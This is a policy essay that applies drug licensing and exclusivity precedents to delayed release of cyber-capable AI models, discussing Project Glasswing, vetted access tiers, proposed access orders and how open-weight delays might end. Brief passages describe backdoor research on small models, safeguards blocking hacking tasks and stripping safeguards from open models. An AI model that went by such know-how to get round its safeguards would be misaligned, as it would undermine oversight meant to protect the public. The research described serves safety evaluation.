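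When only the patent owner knows how to make a medicine, a government needs the owner's cooperation. A voluntary agreement can include training, samples and access to trial data. Threatening a compulsory licence may still help a government get such an agreement, but the threat is weaker than it was against Merck in Brazil because the owner knows that nobody else could make the medicine soon.

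## Who could use a restricted AI capability during the delay

Compulsory licences are limited by licensees' lack of know-how. Hosted AI models mostly avoid this problem, because the developer can let people use a model without teaching them how to build one. It is harder to settle who should get access, who decides this and who may revoke it.

A public-release delay needs exceptions if it is meant to help defenders. If nobody outside the developer can use the model, a hospital's software supplier can't prepare with it and will have no head start on attackers when it is released. Exceptions are less necessary for an open-weight delay, though safeguards meant to stop attackers may still block defenders' work.

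### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to let selected organisations use Mythos Preview before the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

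On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, from industries such as power, water and healthcare. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. Outsiders can't check how well the choices fit this test because the company declined to name the new participants, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported.

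A week later the public got Fable 5, which passed cybersecurity questions to a weaker model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Anthropic at first offered Mythos 5 only through Glasswing, so only selected users had the hacking ability even after the public release. If a law had delayed the capability rather than the model, the delay would not yet have ended.

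### What Glasswing found and fixed

Anthropic's May count of more than 10,000 flaws covers only serious ones. In October the company reported at least 129,000 verified flaws of all kinds between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). That figure comes from a survey that only some partners answered, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times as large. Nobody has published a comparable count of repairs.

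Outsiders can track only the open-source part, in which Anthropic itself scans public code and reports what it finds to the maintainers. The table shows Anthropic's figures for 2 November, as given in KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026).

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Found by the model | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

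Maintainers had therefore patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower figure, 217 fixes, because it counts only entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public register. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, so it has some commercial interest in the subject, but other evidence supports its complaint about the burden on maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner and rated six as minor.

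Glasswing has led to more than the 217 fixes that Poireault (2026) presented as the result of the whole project in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Mozilla made 271 repairs to Firefox alone, and companies like Microsoft and Cisco also repair their own products without reporting it to Anthropic's register.

However, the shortage of people to make repairs seems real. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly, according to its *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May. Meanwhile, business customers used Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this to the companies fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. If so, early access to a better model does little for a project with nobody to write and test the patches, and funding maintainers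 might achieve more.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 publicly catalogued flaws that Anthropic was credited with finding, and it doubts that the danger was as great as Anthropic said. The doubt is reasonable, but a successful head start would also keep the number of exploited flaws low, because defenders would have fixed the flaws before attackers could use them.

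### How selected access works

Anthropic replaced Glasswing's invitations with an application process in October. The table shows the three levels of access in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Test attacks on systems such as power grids |
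| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Applicants prove their identity and describe their work. For Red Team Access, they also need background checks and evidence such as an accreditation or a redacted test report. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the top level. Anthropic normally keeps participants' data to look for misuse, and it may withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. The only remedy it describes for rejected applicants is to apply again after seven days.

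The access levels differ greatly in what they allow. In a test of 50 hacking tasks reported by The Hacker News, safeguards blocked 46 for a user with Defense Access and none for a user with Red Team Access. A legal right to "access" would mean little unless the law specified the level.

OpenAI admitted more people from early on. It started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and by April was expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. The organisations named in OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) were still mostly banks, technology companies and security firms.

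In August, days after delaying a new model, Astra, because of its hacking ability, OpenAI gave defenders a less restricted version of an existing model (Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026)). Its programme, now called Daybreak, has two levels. In OpenAI's own test of advanced hacking requests, the upper level's model completed 95 percent and the lower level's completed 2 percent (OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026)). The terms of its trusted-access programme let OpenAI suspend a customer "in its sole discretion" and without a refund. Both companies therefore write the access rules and judge their own decisions.

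### The people left out

In *Beyond Glasswing*, a Lawfare essay, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) argue that neither programme does enough for hospitals, utilities and port authorities. These organisations run critical systems with old software and few security staff, so a login to a powerful model may not help them. Ee and Kraprayoon want the government to decide which defenders need help first, pay to turn the models into tools that work in a hospital or water plant, and send engineers to install them.

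This seems right about what hospitals lack, but providing much of it would take longer than a delay of three to six months. In that time, the proposal to start with security companies and cloud providers that already serve thousands of smaller customers is probably more useful. OpenAI has since moved in this direction, promising in September $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support over about six months, including a trial with an organisation whose members include public hospitals (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026)).

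In a commentary published by CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, the consultant Brian Williamson objects to any rule that delays defenders. He expects sophisticated attackers to get capable models regardless of the law, so he focuses on whether defenders will have them too. His example is the trouble Hugging Face had with American safeguards after its break-in. The case is strong evidence against a delay without exceptions and against safeguards that treat every user as a suspect. It is weaker evidence for releasing everything at once, because Hugging Face could have done the same work with selected access.

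Security leaders made a similar complaint in June, after the export controls shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Alex Stamos organised a letter to the Commerce Secretary and the National Cyber Director, SC Media reported. Nearly 150 people had signed it by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories said the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" and that other models could find the same bugs and write the same exploits (PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*). The second claim slightly weakens the first, since defenders who can get the same help elsewhere have lost less. But changing tools mid-investigation takes time, and the order didn't exempt even the defenders Anthropic had already vetted.

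Foreign users had the least secure access. Ee and Kraprayoon note that Glasswing's first members were mostly large American firms. The June expansion reportedly brought in NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Ten days later, however, the US government barred all foreign nationals from Mythos 5.

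Independent researchers can apply only for Defense Access, so they can't properly test the abilities that are supposed to justify the restriction. Glasswing's partners also had to keep their findings confidential at first, though Anthropic relaxed this within about a month (ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*). Government testers in the United States and Britain can check some of the developers' claims, but a delay that affects everyone ought to rest on evidence that more people can examine.

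### The risk of leaks

The usual reply to these critics is that each new user gives attackers another way in. If every approved organisation has a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an attacker use its access during the delay, the chance of at least one leak is 5 percent with Glasswing's first 50 members. It rises to 18 percent with 200 organisations and 86 percent with 2,000, the number of organisations and workspaces OpenAI had approved by September. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, and at that scale at least one leak would be practically certain.

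That objection would be decisive if partners received the weights. With hosted access, an attacker who steals a password can use the model only until the provider notices. Security keys, monitoring and limits on the number of users shorten this period or reduce the damage. OpenAI accepts that reduced safeguards carry extra risk but thinks wide access for defenders is worth it.

An attacker could also copy what a partner has already found, such as a list of unpatched flaws, and would still have it after losing access. This is a good reason to let most users examine only their own systems and to restrict large collections of unpatched flaws to very few people.

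There is little public evidence of leaks. Axios reported that worries about Chinese access to Mythos had contributed to the June order, but those worries do not establish that a leak occurred.

### Power during the delay

Selected access also gives its holders an advantage over everyone else. Glasswing's launch partners included the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, whose smaller rivals had to use weaker tools. A company could also use the model to find flaws in a competitor's product and tell its customers about them when it suited the company. There is no public evidence that any partner did this, but a law that created such an advantage should plan for that possibility.

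*After Mythos*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that a single company controlled a model able to endanger critical software worldwide, and that only the company's own choice kept the model restricted. The group wants independent experts to review dangerous models before release. Such a review would help decide when a delay should end, but it wouldn't restrain the people who use the model during the delay.

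Governments can gain even more than companies. The National Security Agency got Mythos through Glasswing, according to an official cited by GovConWire. The agency also decides which models count as "covered" under the June order, and it spies on foreign networks. It could help restrict a model, use the model while others can't, and prefer that some of the flaws it finds stay unpatched. OpenAI's terms bar government users in its trusted-access programme from offensive operations, but outsiders cannot tell whether they comply.

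A law could reduce these risks by requiring every selected user, including government agencies, to report flaws to the software's maker within a set time. It could also require the list of users to be published, except where a name would help attackers. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run projects like Glasswing, which would at least separate the choice of users from the sale of the model. A shorter delay would also leave less time for anyone to exploit the advantage.

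### A right to demand access

An AI counterpart to the compulsory licence could be an "access order" requiring a developer to give a qualified user hosted access at a fair price. The table compares one possible version with Anthropic's current rules.

| | Anthropic's programme | Access order |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Applicants who meet Anthropic's conditions | Operators of essential services, maintainers of widely used software, and security firms working for them |
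| Who decides | Anthropic, with the US government for the top level | A civilian agency with no hacking operations of its own |
| Deadline | From two days to none | 24 hours in an emergency, otherwise 14 days |
| Fee | Anthropic's price | The price other selected users pay |
| After a refusal | A new application | An appeal to an independent panel, decided in seven days |

As with a drug licence, the applicant would normally have to ask the owner first. It would also have to name the systems it wants to protect, list the staff who will use the model and accept monitoring. If the agency missed its deadline, the applicant would automatically get the equivalent of Defense Access, but never a higher level. The developer could cut off a user immediately for suspected misuse, provided it explained the decision to the agency within a day. The developer could also appeal against an order, but the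 user would keep access during the appeal unless there was evidence of misuse.

The right should apply only after the developer has given someone outside the company access to the model. Otherwise the agency might force the developer to share a model it is holding back because it behaves dangerously. Under this rule, a developer could avoid all orders by giving no outsiders access, but that would also postpone its own public release if the delay period starts only when selected users get access.

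The fee can be simpler than a drug royalty because running a model has a measurable cost. At the Mythos Preview price of $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, an investigation that reads 200 million tokens and writes 10 million would cost $6,250. A large hospital network could easily pay this, and a public fund could pay it on behalf of a volunteer maintainer. The law needs a way to set the price, because otherwise a developer could in effect refuse an applicant by quoting an absurdly high one.

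### A hospital network under attack

Suppose criminals shut down a network of twelve hospitals on a Friday night, 40 days into a 90-day public-release delay. The hospitals want to use the restricted model to work out what the malicious code does and which machines it has reached. A two-week review would come too late, and even Anthropic's two-day target is slow. Under the emergency rule, the hospitals would have a decision by Saturday night.

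They would probably also need an outside firm to use the model for them. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service that a security firm offers its customers, which it aims to process in about a week, so an access order would have to cover the hospitals' contractor from the start. Patient records are also a difficulty because Anthropic normally insists on retaining data. It plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control, but this option wasn't yet generally available under its October rules.

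Most of these problems disappear if the hospitals and their contractor qualify in advance and only need to activate their access on the night. The right passes this test, but mainly because of paperwork done months earlier. A developer may also help without being ordered to. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free use, along with technical help. A legal right matters more to victims who get less attention.

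### A foreign government

Suppose instead that Brazil's government wants to use the capability to check its tax and electricity systems for security flaws. It has a real need, since attackers can reach those systems from anywhere. But Brazil also has an intelligence service, and the early stages of defending a network look much like the early stages of attacking one. An American agency would find it hard to tell whether the user was defending or attacking, and American officials would be very unlikely to let a foreign government overrule them on appeal.

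Brazil couldn't easily solve this with an order of its own. It could license Merck's efavirenz patent because the patent was Brazilian, but it has no direct power over servers in Virginia. It could threaten the developer's sales in Brazil, though the same threat would be stronger from the European Union.

The access order fails this test. An agreement between governments that gives a civilian security agency the equivalent of Defense Access for named systems is more realistic. Brazil would still benefit when Glasswing's members repaired software that Brazilians use, but nobody else is likely to repair the programs Brazil's government wrote for itself.

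### Slow procedures and credible threats

The only completed shipment programme under the drug export route took nearly four years to arrange, but an AI delay may last only three months. If paperwork takes up the first month, a defender's chance of a head start falls from 35 to about 24 percent under the earlier assumptions (m = 2, s = 0.95). Firm deadlines and advance approval therefore matter more than a perfect list of criteria.

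The medicine cases also suggest that an access order could be useful even if the agency rarely issued one. Drug companies often made concessions when they believed a government's threat, but they have little reason to fear a march-in request. An access order would be a fairly credible threat, because the developer already has a working model and nobody needs to build a factory. The agency might still have to issue a few orders early on to convince developers that it was willing to use them.

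A developer could also comply in name only, for instance by granting access but letting its safeguards block the work. The law would need a penalty for this, like the one for drug companies that refuse to sell samples to generic makers.

### Why an order should never cover weights

A developer can end hosted access quickly. In June the White House gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with its order, according to Fortune (2026), and the company switched off both models worldwide. If the agency approved the wrong applicant, the developer could stop further use within minutes, although the applicant would keep whatever it had already learned.

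An order to hand over weights would leave no such remedy, because the recipient could pass on copies before the developer won an appeal. Drug companies object similarly to the forced disclosure of trade secrets, but the objection is stronger for weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model, whereas someone who learns how to make a vaccine still needs a factory and a regulator's approval. If a user can't send data to an outside provider, the developer could keep control of the weights by running the model in a secure data centre near the user.

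Defenders can't fully rely on access that is easy to withdraw. GovConWire reported that even parts of the National Security Agency lost Mythos 5 because of the June order. An access order could protect users, much as TRIPS protects a licensee whose licence ends early. It could guarantee, say, 14 days' notice before access ends for any reason other than misuse, so that a hospital doesn't lose its tools halfway through a repair.

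## What would happen when the delay ends

When a drug's exclusivity ends, other companies are allowed to sell copies, but they still have to work out how to make the drug, win the regulator's approval and persuade doctors and insurers to use it. Similarly, when an AI delay ends, a developer could be allowed to publish its model but not want to. A legislature that wants the public to get the model's weights would have to require their release, and it would share the blame if the release did harm.

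### Expiry without access

The first American biosimilar of Humira went on sale in 2023, eight years after the drug's exclusivity ended. Several companies launched biosimilars that year, some at list prices more than 80 percent below Humira's, but after twelve months the biosimilars together had only about 2 percent of the market. Most drug plans still covered Humira, partly because its maker, AbbVie, offered large rebates. The biosimilars' share rose sharply only after CVS Caremark, which manages drug benefits for insurers and employers, dropped Humira from its main lists of covered drugs in April 2024.

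Some biologics may never be copied, because biosimilars are expensive to develop and few companies would make one for a drug with small sales.

The public should get access soon after a public-release delay ends, because the developer wants to start selling, but the end of an open-weight delay may not lead to the weights being released. A generic maker can buy a tablet and analyse it, whereas customers of a hosted model never receive the weights. Rivals can distil the model or train their own without waiting for the delay to end. The end of an open-weight delay therefore matters only for developers that want to publish their weights, and would change nothing for a company like Anthropic, which had not released any open-weight models by July 2026.

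### Antitrust protection in return for weights

The leading labs have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbor, which would protect them from liability when they cooperate against security threats such as the theft and distillation of their models. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a proposed bill meant to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation of this kind.

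Under the Manhattan Institute's proposal, a lab that claimed the protection would have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once they had passed independent risk evaluations. American open releases are voluntary and irregular, so software companies can't plan around them and increasingly start with Chinese models. The think tank also cites tests in which Chinese models were far easier to jailbreak than American ones.

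The trade only works if the labs value the exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for one a ruse. If companies can already cooperate on security lawfully, they have little reason to give up their weights for an exemption. If they want it because it would help them coordinate against competitors, the public would be giving up a lot to get the weights. The trade makes most sense if fear of lawsuits is holding back useful security work.

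Scott Hemphill's objection to the proposed 15-year drug exclusivity also applies to AI labs. Companies accept a voluntary trade only when they expect to gain from it. The first labs to sign up would probably be those with the least to lose from publishing, such as those whose older models no longer earn much. A law would also have to define "capable", or a lab could keep to the schedule by publishing a model too weak to be useful. The law could require the open version to match, say, what the lab's best closed model could do a year earlier.

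The schedule would also be only as predictable as the tests. A company that had planned a product around a June release would have to change its plans if the evaluators failed the model in May. Starting the tests several months before the release date would help.

### Small versions of large models

*Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every frontier lab be required to publish a small "analog model" within one to three months of deploying a frontier model. The small model would be trained on the same data and distilled from the large one. It would have between 0.5 and 5 percent as many parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), so a lab with a model of 2 trillion parameters would publish one of 10 billion to 100 billion. The scheme would be voluntary or subsidised in its first year and compulsory after that. Regulators could fine a lab that failed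 to comply or suspend its future releases.

The small model is meant to give outside researchers something to study, not to give customers a cheap substitute. This works only if their findings also hold for the large model. In one experiment that Upadhyay and colleagues cite, researchers studied a model of 0.5 billion parameters with a backdoor, a hidden bad behaviour that a trigger sets off, and found an adjustment to the model's internal activity that almost eliminated the behaviour. When they translated the adjustment for models of 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, the backdoor's success rate fell from about 100 percent to under 5 percent. In another study, researchers transferred similar adjustments from models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters to one of 8 billion.

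These results are encouraging, but the largest jump in size was eightfold. An analog model would be 20 to 200 times smaller than the original, and a fix that transfers across an eightfold difference may not transfer across one that large.

The cost estimate also looks too low. Upadhyay and colleagues put the total for an 8-billion-parameter analog at $92,759, including $70,053 for 5,700 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time to train it from scratch. Meta reported using about 1.3 million GPU-hours for its own 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in 2024, which would cost about $16 million at the same hourly price. An analog that has to learn from all of a frontier model's training data would probably cost closer to $16 million, which a lab that spends billions of dollars a year could still afford.

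The size cap may do little for safety in the long run, because small models keep improving. A 100-billion-parameter analog of some future model could be as good at hacking as the best models of 2026. Safety would then depend on the security evaluation that the proposal requires before release. That evaluation could conflict with the three-month deadline. If testers found a serious problem in the last week, either the deadline or the safety requirement would have to be relaxed.

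### What Hatch-Waxman makes companies disclose

Upadhyay and colleagues cite the Hatch-Waxman Act as a precedent for their proposal. They write that it requires firms to "disclose chemical formulations and clinical trial results" so that others can make generics after the patent expires.

Generic makers rely on the original trials without seeing the data. The brand-name company has to list its patents but doesn't have to publish its formula or manufacturing process, which generic makers usually work out from samples of the drug.

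One provision of the Act comes closer to supporting the claim. Once the FDA has approved a first generic, or could have, the government must release undisclosed safety and effectiveness data on request, unless there are "extraordinary circumstances". But this duty falls on the government, not the company, and the release comes too late to help the first generic maker win approval. Companies also disclose a good deal in their patents and, under a 2007 law, in a public register of trial results, but neither requirement comes from Hatch-Waxman.

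The Act is a good precedent for letting competitors build on a company's work, but not for making the company publish a working version of its product. The case for analog models doesn't depend on the comparison, but without it, supporters can't offer the reassurance that drug companies have lived with a similar rule for forty years.

### xAI's promises

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has come closest to a voluntary schedule. It has published the weights of older Grok models after newer ones came out, but the wait has grown longer each time.

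| Model | First available to users | Weights published | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | March 2024 | 4 months |
| Grok 2, which Musk called Grok 2.5 | August 2024 | August 2025 | About 12 months |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | Apparently not by August 2026 | At least 18 months |

In August 2025 Musk wrote that xAI would open Grok 3 "in about 6 months" (Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5*). In February 2026, when the six months were up, he answered "Yes" when asked whether xAI would still do it (TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026)). *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3* reports that the model was still unavailable a year after the original promise. That page only summarises an online discussion, so the last row of the table is less certain than the others.

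xAI's openness also had limits. European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* records that the company published the weights but no training code, and an engineer quoted by Deccan Chronicle said the licence had "some anti-competitive terms". A law that required publication would have to specify the licence as well as the date. Upadhyay and colleagues do this for analog models, which would come with a standard permissive licence and a description of how the lab trained them.

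Other companies have a mixed record of releasing open models as planned. OpenAI kept a pledge to release strong open models when it published GPT-OSS in August 2025, while Meta delayed its largest open model, Behemoth (AI Frontiers, *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, 2025). A year later, Meta promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks (Ars Technica, *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI*, 2026). Moonshot scheduled the release of Kimi K3's weights for 27 July 2026, eleven days after the model's launch (Forkast, *25 tech giants defend open weight AI*).

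None of these promises was binding, so a customer who had planned a product around Grok 3 in February 2026 had no legal recourse.

### Software licences that open on a date

Some software companies have solved this problem with a licence that changes automatically. Under the Business Source License, which the database company MariaDB began using in 2016, a company publishes its source code immediately. Anyone may read, change and test the code, but using it in a live business generally requires a paid licence unless the company allows it. Each version comes under an open-source licence on a date fixed in advance, at most four years after that version is published. HashiCorp, which makes tools for managing cloud servers, adopted the same licence in 2023 with a four-year wait.

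Even a company that has lost interest will meet this deadline, because it doesn't have to do anything when the date arrives. Users already have the code and are only waiting for permission to use it freely.

For the same reason, the method wouldn't work for a safety delay, which is meant to keep a dangerous capability from attackers. Criminals would ignore the terms if a lab published its weights under a restrictive licence. Large companies would probably respect them, so the licence could still enforce a delay meant to protect the developer's income.

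Escrow would be a closer equivalent for weights. The developer would deposit an encrypted copy with a third party, which would publish it on the set date even if the developer had changed its mind or gone bankrupt. But the deposit would give thieves another target, and someone would still need the power to stop the release if the model turned out to be dangerous.

A long wait also makes a release less valuable. Under software licences with a delay, each version becomes free on its own date, so the free version is always an old one without the latest security fixes. A four-year delay would make the scheduled opening of AI models nearly worthless. A model opened in December 2026 would date from around the launch of ChatGPT. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are already only about four months behind closed ones.

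### Weights that nobody can recall

The maker of a contaminated generic drug can recall it, and the FDA can withdraw its approval, but nobody can recall published weights. More than 200 companies and organisations signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter in favour of open models. Even that letter acknowledges that developers can't control weights once they are released and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

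A fixed release date is chosen before anyone knows what will happen during the delay. Defenders may have fallen behind, or testers may discover in the last week that the model can do something nobody expected. A mistaken release can't be undone while anyone keeps a copy, whereas holding back a harmless model for another three months is a real but temporary loss to the people who would have used it.

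Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* addresses this difference, although the company publishes open models itself. It proposes widening access in stages, starting with hosted access for a limited group, then monitored access for the public, and eventually release of the weights. In an intermediate stage, customers could train a model further on the provider's servers without receiving the weights. (Thinking Machines sells such a service, so it has some commercial interest in the idea.) Access would widen only when the evidence supports it, and publication would not be automatic.

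Before publishing its Inkling models, Thinking Machines trained versions of them to comply with harmful requests, because users could easily remove the safeguards. These versions added nothing to what people could already do with other open models, and four outside organisations reached broadly similar conclusions in their own tests. Inkling was an easy case because it was not at the frontier. The company does not say what evidence would justify the next stage for a stronger model, or how to measure whether defenders are ready.

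Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls for the government to review open models as it reviews closed ones. It also discusses the common objection that testing open models is pointless because people can strip out the safeguards, sometimes within minutes. The Inkling tests suggest that a reviewer could remove the safeguards before testing.

### Delays that never end

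Conversely, a temporary restriction might become permanent because officials keep finding reasons to extend it. Economists have long complained that FDA officials are blamed for approving harmful drugs but rarely for delaying good ones, because the patients who suffer from a delay rarely know whom to blame. An official deciding whether to release a model's weights would be in the same position. If officials renewed a three-month restriction nine times out of ten, 66 percent of the restricted models would still be closed after four decisions (0.9^4), and 43 percent after eight.

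The industry letter objects to premature restrictions, but its reasoning also applies to extensions. It calls for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" and argues that closed models are not safe by default, since attackers can breach them and outsiders may not notice when they fail. AI Frontiers warns that keeping the best models behind paywalls because of speculative risks could lead to "digital feudalism".

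These are fair reasons to put the burden of proof on the regulator, but test results should be enough to meet it. Requiring "demonstrated" harm is too demanding if it means harm that has already happened, because by then the weights would be public.

Of the three leading American labs, only Anthropic didn't sign the letter. OpenAI and Google were also missing at first but signed within days, according to *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026). In its reply, Anthropic said it had never advocated a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". It wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with weaker models exempt. On this view, testing should determine whether open weights add risk.

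Masnick was not persuaded, and the post's full title says Anthropic "just wants to ban everything that makes them good". The disagreement is about what counts as passing. A test that fails any model whose safeguards users can remove would fail every capable open model, which amounts to a ban. Many open models should pass if the test fails only those that give attackers substantially more help than they can already get. Developers might also make stronger models pass by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. Early results for biology are promising, but a clever enough model might work out what was left out.

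The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* argues that the irreversible spread of weights is not by itself a reason to treat open models as a weapons threat. Making a biological weapon also requires materials, a laboratory and practical skill, and closed models can supply much of the same text. This is a good argument for measuring how much a particular model would help someone make a weapon, but it is less useful if the model turns out to help a great deal.

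### Four ways to end a delay

The delay could end automatically on a set date, or end automatically unless a regulator produces evidence against the release. The weights could stay closed until the model passes a test. Or the developer could offer hosted access first and publish the weights later, when the evidence supports it.

The choice matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose 100 models reach the end of their delay, 90 harmless and 10 dangerous. Testers clear 60 of the harmless models and identify five of the dangerous ones. They can't reach a firm conclusion about the other 35, of which 30 are harmless and five are dangerous.

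| How the delay ends | Harmless models with public weights | Dangerous models with public weights |
|---|---|---|
| Automatically | 90 | 10 |
| Automatically, unless a regulator shows cause | 90 | 5 |
| Only after a passed test | 60 | 0 |
| Hosted access first, weights after a passed test | 60, with the other 30 available as hosted models | 0 |

An automatic end does worst in this example because it releases five models that testers know to be dangerous. Its advantage is that it gives nobody a power to extend the delay that they could abuse.

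The show-cause rule would release the 35 unclear models that a required test would hold back. Thirty of these are harmless and five are dangerous, so releasing them is worthwhile only if a dangerous release does less than six times as much harm as a harmless one does good. That might be true for hacking once defenders have had time to make repairs, but it almost certainly isn't for a model that could help start a pandemic.

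Hosted access changes the calculation because people can use the model while they wait for the weights. If it gives them 80 percent of the benefit and monitoring prevents serious misuse, publishing the 30 harmless models adds only the remaining 20 percent. Publishing without a passed test would then be worthwhile only if a dangerous model did less than 1.2 times as much harm as a harmless one does good (30 × 0.2 / 5). This makes it much easier to justify waiting for a passed test. The 80 percent is a guess, though, and would be too high for a hospital that can't send its records to an outside server.

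A delay on public access to a hosted model can reasonably end on a fixed date, since the developer can still switch the model off afterwards. For the release of weights, a show-cause rule seems reasonable if the main danger is hacking, and a required test seems reasonable if the main danger is biological. A model that poses both dangers should have to pass the biology test before anyone publishes its weights.

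A law that requires developers to publish a model when the delay ends needs more safeguards than one that only permits it. Under an ordinary open-weight delay, a developer that has doubts about its model can keep it closed after the deadline. A scheduled opening would remove that choice, so the model should have to pass a test first, and the developer should be able to present evidence against the release.

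A show-cause rule also needs a limit on extensions, but a strict limit would bring back the automatic release of dangerous models. The rule could instead require the regulator to prove its case again every three months, using new evidence about the model or about defenders' progress. An extension would also end once anyone could download an equally dangerous model elsewhere. As long as Chinese labs keep publishing strong models, this condition would probably end most extensions based on hacking risk within months.
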